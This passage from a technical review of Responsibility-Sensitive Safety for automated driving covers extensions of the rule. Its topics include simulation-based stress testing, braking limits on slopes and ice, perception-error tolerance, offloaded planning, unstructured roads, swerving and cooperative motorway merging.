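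One of their changes replaces the rear car's maximum acceleration in the formula, as the French variant RSS+ also does. How much this can shorten the gap depends on the other parameters, and the reduction is largest where the original formula assumes that the rear car might accelerate hard. For a car holding a steady 100 km/h, setting the term to zero shortens the gap by about 4 m with Hasuo's values and by about 21 m with those of Hekmatnejad and colleagues.

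### Using RSS to find failures in simulation

Engineers can easily cause a crash in simulation by driving another vehicle into the car being tested. They learn more from crashes that the car could have avoided, and several groups have used RSS to identify these.

*Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) studied a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. A learning program controlled the pedestrian's movements and the errors in the car's sensors, and was rewarded for causing likely collisions. With that reward alone, it mostly found crashes in which the car was not at fault under RSS. In one, the car was passing correctly and the pedestrian walked into its side.

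The group, from Stanford University and the University of Illinois, then changed the reward so that a crash counted only if the car had broken the RSS rules beforehand. In most of the crashes that the program now found, the car had behaved improperly for more than a quarter of the simulation. In one of these, sensor errors kept the car from stopping for a pedestrian who had stepped out in front of it. The new reward guaranteed that every crash would involve some improper behaviour, but the experiment showed that such crashes existed and that the program could find them.

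Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and Fainekos (2020), in *Search-based Test-Case Generation by Monitoring Responsibility Safety Rules*, used RSS to filter tests. Two of them worked at Arizona State University and the third at a Toyota research institute. They simulated 1,000 random drives on a three-lane motorway, with two other vehicles moving unpredictably around the test car. They then checked each drive against RSS and against a plain rule that vehicles must not come closer than a fixed distance:

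| | Kept the plain rule | Broke the plain rule |
|---|---|---|
| Kept RSS | 387 | 384 |
| Broke RSS | 19 | 210 |

The group discarded the 384 drives that broke only the plain rule, reasoning that the test car had done nothing wrong. They kept the 19 that only RSS flagged, counting them as risky driving that had not led to a collision.

Some of the 384 discarded drives may contain real errors by the test car that stricter parameters would have caught. As printed, the parameters assume that the front car brakes at no more than 2.5 m/s² and require the rear car to brake at 4 m/s² or more. These values again fall outside Hasuo's proof, and under them two cars driving at 20 m/s would need no gap.

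The group also used an optimization program to search for bad drives. When the search targeted violations of the plain rule, 594 of 1,000 drives also broke RSS. When it targeted RSS violations directly, only 58 of 350 drives (17%) broke RSS, compared with 23% of the random drives. The robustness value may have been a poor guide for the search because it puts metres and m/s² on one scale.

Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026), also from the University of Macau, loosened the RSS distances in *ScenePilot* for a different purpose, which was to find difficult tests. The group considers the original distances deliberately conservative. That suits a car on the road but is a drawback in this search, because many near-crashes that a good driver could still escape already count as unsafe. They therefore calculated a physical limit, assuming that cars react instantly and brake as hard as they can, and allowing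 for steering out of the way. If the gap is below this limit, a crash is unavoidable, so the test can't be used to judge the car's driving.

A learning program then controlled another vehicle and tried to make the test car crash while leaving it a way to avoid the collision. Across eight types of traffic situation, 89.3% of the runs ended in a collision, compared with 83.1% for the best earlier method. Ruan and colleagues also retrained one driving program on these tests, and its crash rate on routes not used in training fell from 85.4% to 7.2%. Retraining on tests from the best earlier method lowered the rate to 13.4%.

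The driving programs in these main tests were simple, with only four inputs: the distance to the next point on the route, the vehicle's speed, its rate of turning and whether another vehicle was ahead. More capable systems crashed much less often. On 100 left turns across traffic, a program that drives from raw sensor data crashed in 16% of runs, and the CARLA simulator's autopilot crashed in 11%.

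## Physical conditions, sensing errors and roads without lanes

The proofs take the braking limits as given. On a real road, a car's braking depends on its tyres and on the road's surface and shape, which can change within a few metres. In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019), Koopman, Osyk and Weast worked out how these conditions affect the safe distance. Koopman and Osyk were at Edge Case Research, a safety company in Pittsburgh, and Weast was at Intel, which funded the research.

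### Slopes, curves and ice

The friction between tyres and road limits braking. The largest possible friction force is the coefficient of friction μ times the force that presses the car onto the road. On a slope of angle θ that force is smaller than on the flat, and gravity also pulls the car downhill. Together, these effects limit braking on a descent to

$$a = g\,(\mu\cos\theta - \sin\theta)$$

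where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². With μ at 0.7, a car can brake at 6.9 m/s² on the flat and at 5.9 m/s² on a 10% descent. With μ at 0.1, as on ice, it cannot stop on that descent at all.

Curves also leave less grip for braking, because the tyres have to turn the car. At 25 m/s on a bend with a radius of 200 m, turning requires a lateral acceleration of 3.1 m/s². This reduces the braking available on a flat road from 6.9 m/s² to about 6.1 m/s².

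Koopman and colleagues keep the RSS formula for ordinary cases and use this physics to examine which braking values it should contain. In their example, both cars drive at 25 m/s, the response time is 0.5 s and the rear car may accelerate at 0.3g. If the front car can brake at up to 1g and the rear car is guaranteed to brake at 0.6g or more, the rear car covers 12.9 m while responding and 59.5 m while braking. The front car needs 31.9 m to stop, so the safe distance is 40.5 m. The table shows the effect of weaker guaranteed braking by the rear car.

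| Rear car brakes at least at | Front car brakes at up to 0.5g | Front car brakes at up to 1g |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6g | 8.8 m | 40.5 m |
| 0.4g | 38.4 m | 70.3 m |
| 0.3g | 68.2 m | 100.1 m |
| 0.1g | 306.3 m | 338.2 m |
| 0.05g (ice) | 663.5 m | 695.3 m |

A car that always allowed for ice would have to stay almost 700 m behind the car in front, even on a dry summer day. If both cars are known to be on ice and each can brake at between 0.05g and 0.1g, the distance the formula requires falls only to about 409 m.

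Milder values make the car usable but weaken the proof's guarantee on real roads. Most cars are not designed to brake harder than 1g, but an owner can fit better tyres or brakes. Two cars on the same stretch of road can also have different grip, which the theorem does not cover. In snow, for example, the front car may brake on a cleared wheel track while the car behind, slightly to one side, slides on ice.

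As a remedy, Koopman and colleagues propose dividing a car's operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which it is designed to drive, into many small regions, which they call micro-ODDs. One region might cover flat, dry motorway at 54 to 56 mph, and another hills with patches of ice. Each has its own braking limits and safe distance, and RSS can be proved within those limits. The car estimates which region it is in and switches as conditions change. It can use indirect evidence for this estimate, so near freezing it should treat a bridge as icy before it has detected any ice.

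Under the proposal, the proof still holds within each region, and the uncertainty lies in choosing the region. Koopman and colleagues left the mathematics of that choice to future work. Switching late also helps little. A car following at 40.5 m when it reaches ice will still be some 650 m too close, even if it switches to the right region at once.

They also corrected the formula. The original compares only where the two cars come to rest. If the rear car brakes harder, it can hit the front car midway through braking, even though its calculated stopping point is further back. If the front car in the example brakes at no more than 0.3g and the rear car at 0.6g or more, the original formula gives a safe distance of zero and the corrected one gives 2.2 m. For the settings with which Hekmatnejad and colleagues' monitor accepted bumper-to-bumper driving at 108 km/h, the corrected formula gives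 about 3 m.

### Errors in what the car perceives

RSS also assumes that the measured positions and speeds are correct. *PURSS* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2020), by researchers at the University of Waterloo in Canada and at Intel, proposed a version of the rules that tolerates errors in perception. The perception software supplies the set of possible states of the world that it cannot rule out at a chosen level of confidence. For example, it gives a distance as a range, and may identify a parked van only as an "obstacle". The car may then do only what RSS would permit in all of those states.

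The extra distance the rear car needs depends on the kind of sensing error. For two cars at 30 m/s, Hasuo's example values give a safe distance of 69.9 m. If the measured distance may be wrong by 25 cm and the front car's speed by 0.5 m/s, the rear car needs a measured gap of about 72 m. If the software cannot tell whether the object ahead is a moving car or a stationary obstacle, the rear car has to keep the safe distance for a stationary obstacle, which is about 126 m.

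The two accuracy figures in this example come from sample requirements in Czarnecki's 2019 talk, *Uncertainty-Centric Safety Assurance of ML-Based Perception for Automated Driving*. He would accept an error level of one in ten thousand for telling a vehicle from a stationary obstacle, and would require that accuracy only 90% of the time, because a car in doubt can stop. For detecting whether anything is blocking the lane at all, he asks for an error level of one in a billion, all the time, with the distance correct to 5 cm. Czarnecki concluded that nobody at the time could assure machine learning to the level that collision avoidance needs, and saw its role as anticipating risks further ahead.

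PURSS also gives engineers a way to test perception software. As *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) explains, engineers compare the actions RSS permits given what the software perceived with those it permits given a trusted reference. Any action permitted only in the first case is potentially dangerous. Mistakes that do not change which actions are permitted do not matter for safety, so software will not fail the test for misjudging the speed of a car far away on another road.

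#### Adding the errors to a finished model

Kobayashi, Salay and colleagues (2021), in *Robustifying Controller Specifications of Cyber-Physical Systems Against Perceptual Uncertainty*, automated a similar idea. Japanese public funds paid for most of the work, and the group included Hasuo and Czarnecki. Hasuo describes the result as a more general form of the PURSS method. An engineer first writes a controller that assumes perfect sensors and proves it safe. The software then changes it in two steps:

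1. It gives the model two copies of the world, the true one and the perceived one, which may differ by a stated amount. The controller decides on the basis of the perceived copy, but its actions change the true one. The model may now be unsafe.
2. Where the controller can't tell which of several situations it is in, the software restricts it to actions that the original design allowed in all of them. If there are none, it looks for any of the original actions that would be safe in all of them, even if the design intended that action for a different situation.

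The worked example is a heater that must keep a swimming pool between 30 and 40°C. Suppose its thermometer can be off by 3°C. At a reading of 29°C, the controller is allowed to add 11 degrees, but if the water is actually at 32°C, this heats it to 43°C. In a version that also limits temperature changes to save energy, restricting the controller to shared actions works for errors of up to 2°C. Borrowing actions from other situations works for errors of up to 5°C but gives up that limit.

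The method needs a firm bound on measurement error and assumes that errors do not build up from one measurement to the next. Both conditions are more plausible for a thermometer than for a camera. The method also works in discrete steps, whereas cars move continuously. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) nevertheless used the same modelling language, Event-B, for a car with an RSS-based safety architecture.

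#### Objects the car does not detect

If the software misses an object, it has no range of possible distances for that object. Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2020), in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, point out that a car which has not detected the vehicle ahead cannot guarantee even the first RSS principle. They argue that RSS prescribes behaviour but offers no way to judge whether a car perceives enough to behave that way. This weakness underlies Czarnecki's strictest requirement, because PURSS works only if the set of possible states includes one that contains the missed object.

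A group at the University of Tübingen uses RSS distances to decide which missed objects matter. Their program is given the true position of every object in a recording. It predicts how each object and the car will move over slightly more than the car's braking time, and marks an undetected object as critical if the gap between them falls below the RSS safe distance. It then estimates the speed of a hypothetical collision and lowers the perception system's score accordingly, multiplying it by 0.75 for a probable minor injury and reducing it to zero for a probable death. This scoring can only be done afterwards or in simulation, because the objects a car has missed are not known while it is driving.

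### Driving functions computed outside the car

Some researchers want to save computing power in the car by running parts of the driving software on a nearby server. That lengthens the response time, since data must travel over a mobile network. In *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026), Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz of Ulm University use RSS to decide when a car can tolerate the delay.

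The researchers timed how long a simulated car took to react when an object appeared in front of it, with 500 runs for each set-up. As the response time, they took the value that 99% of runs stayed below, which was 0.319 s with planning in the car and 0.450 s with planning on the server. Switching back to the car's own planner took a further 0.054 s if that planner was already running at a low rate, and 0.096 s if it was not.

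They use these times to define an additional state, *guarded*, between safe and dangerous. In this state, the gap is too small for the server to respond in time but large enough for the car to switch back and respond itself. With Hasuo's braking values and both cars at 30 m/s, the situation is guarded when the gap is between about 73 and 77 m. The server keeps planning in the guarded state while the car gets its own planner ready. Below 73 m, the car takes over and makes the proper response.

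In simulation, the car used the server less than it did under two earlier methods from the same laboratory, but it also spent less time relying on the server in dangerous situations. The group then made eight drives on public roads with a 5G connection. The car went from safe to guarded and back to safe seven times, each time avoiding an unnecessary switch. It went from guarded to dangerous six times, with its own planner ready, and directly from safe to dangerous four times, without time to prepare.

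The 99% figure fits poorly with the theorem, which treats ρ as a limit the car never exceeds. Dehler and colleagues acknowledge that software running ten times a second would exceed their value about once every ten seconds. They consider this acceptable because the next attempt follows a tenth of a second later and will probably be on time. That is a reasonable engineering judgement, but it makes the guarantee probabilistic.

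### Roads without lanes

All the distances so far depend on lanes. RSS measures lengthwise position along the lane and sideways position across it, so even a winding road can be treated as straight. *Slow Down, Move Over* notes that this also keeps the equations of motion simple.

Cars in a car park have no shared direction along which to measure distances. If two cars approach each other at a right angle, what is lengthwise for one is sideways for the other, so which gap became unsafe last would depend on which car's direction is used. Steering complicates this further because a turning car moves lengthwise and sideways at once. Dehler and colleagues note that junctions and roundabouts also need more than distances within one lane, although there the planned routes at least show where paths cross.

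For unstructured roads, the 2017 Mobileye paper replaces the two distances with a comparison of every path each car might follow while it responds and brakes to a halt. The situation is safe if no path of one car could lead to a collision with the other. If this condition no longer holds, the cars must brake, but one may continue if its way forward stays clear of every path the other might take while braking.

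Suppose two cars in a car park are each driving at 5 m/s towards the same point. With Hasuo's values, each needs about 5.5 m to respond and stop. If both are further than that from the point and neither turns, their braking paths cannot meet. If they can turn, their possible paths cover a wider area, so the cars need more room. The rule for roads without lanes therefore needs a limit on how sharply a car may steer while braking, unlike the lane-based rule.

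Pedestrians raise a similar problem even on ordinary streets. In one simulated encounter, Corso and colleagues treated a pedestrian like another vehicle in the lane-based rules. The sideways gap was unsafe from the start and the lengthwise gap became unsafe as they drew closer, so the rules required braking. The car braked hard and missed the pedestrian. But if someone steps off the kerb just in front of a car, the sideways gap becomes unsafe last. The rule for two cars then requires only that they stop moving sideways towards each other. A car going straight already complies, so only the separate duty to evade would make it brake. The 2017 paper has separate rules for pedestrians, which require cars to brake for a person who entered the road at a safe distance, even if that person doesn't have priority.

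Tests by other groups have covered only parts of this. *eRSS-RAMP* (Lin, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2024) summarises two of them. Orzechowski and colleagues calculated all the positions vehicles could reach and used them to verify cars running RSS, but only at low speeds. Pasch and colleagues applied RSS to pedestrians, but on structured roads and only for lengthwise distances. A crowded car park, where people and cars move in any direction, is harder than either case.

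### Swerving, merging and asking for room

In RSS, the proper response for a car that is too close to the one in front is to brake. De Iaco, Smith and Czarnecki (2020), in *Universally Safe Swerve Manoeuvres for Autonomous Driving*, also allow the car to swerve into a free lane or onto the shoulder. They prove that no collision occurs if every vehicle keeps the following distance they derive and obeys the rest of RSS. At higher speeds, this distance is shorter than the one needed for braking alone.

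A rough calculation shows that swerving takes more distance than braking at low speed but less at high speed. A car that moves 3 m sideways, accelerating at 3 m/s² to one side and then the other, needs 2 s at any speed. At 10 m/s it covers 20 m in that time, whereas braking to a halt at 4 m/s² takes 12.5 m. At 30 m/s the swerve takes 60 m and braking takes 112.5 m.

Ordinary RSS treats a car as a point that can accelerate sideways without turning, but a real car has to turn, and its corners swing out as it does. De Iaco and colleagues therefore used a model with steered wheels in their proof and enlarged the car's outline to allow for the rotation. The resulting swerve distances agreed well with those from a more detailed model that includes tyre forces, as long as sideways acceleration stayed limited.

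The shorter distance also depends on assumptions that ordinary RSS does not need. The car must have free space beside it. No vehicle may brake and swerve at the same time, and a vehicle that has swerved far enough to clear the one ahead may not return to its old lane. Each car must also allow for a swerve by the car in front. The free space is the most doubtful assumption, because shorter gaps would be most useful in heavy traffic, where the next lane is often full.

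Other extensions add caution. RSS+, by Oboril and colleagues, is unrelated to the French variant of the same name and has a car act early in situations that could become dangerous. This requires judging which situations are likely to get worse, which the basic formula does not do. Lin and colleagues warn that RSS+ may make a car overcautious. Qi and colleagues have automated cars keep an extra gap to compensate for the mistakes of nearby human drivers.

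Lin and colleagues at the University of Tokyo designed eRSS-RAMP, a planner meant to merge a car onto a motorway quickly while keeping the RSS distances. It has two modes. Without cooperation, the planner allows for a vehicle behind the merging car in the main lane accelerating as hard as possible for the first half of the lane change. The car merges only if a safe distance would still remain, and otherwise stops before its own lane ends. With cooperation, the merging car sends the other car the merging point and the distance it needs, and the other car slows gently to make room. If the other car doesn't answer, the merging car returns to the first mode.

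They simulated a merge next to one other vehicle, with four planners:

| Planner | Length of merge | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Constant speed | 300 m | 13.5 s |
| Earlier planner with speed control | 160 m | 12.8 s |
| eRSS-RAMP without cooperation | 128 m | 4.8 s |
| eRSS-RAMP with cooperation | 75 m | 3.4 s |

The paper's main result is that the merge was 53.0% shorter and 73.5% faster in the cooperative mode than with the earlier planner. Without cooperation, it was still 20% shorter and 63% faster than with the earlier planner, partly because the car accelerated to about 30 m/s to get ahead, while the earlier planner slowed it to below 10 m/s. In a second simulation, the vehicle ahead braked suddenly while a line of cars approached in the next lane. Before changing lanes, the car slowed to 4.9 m/s without cooperation but only to 16.6 m/s with it.

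Lin and colleagues state their merging rules as definitions and test them in simulation, but they do not give a proof like the one De Iaco and colleagues give for swerving. The cooperative results also assume that every message arrives after half a millisecond and that the other cars do as they are asked.
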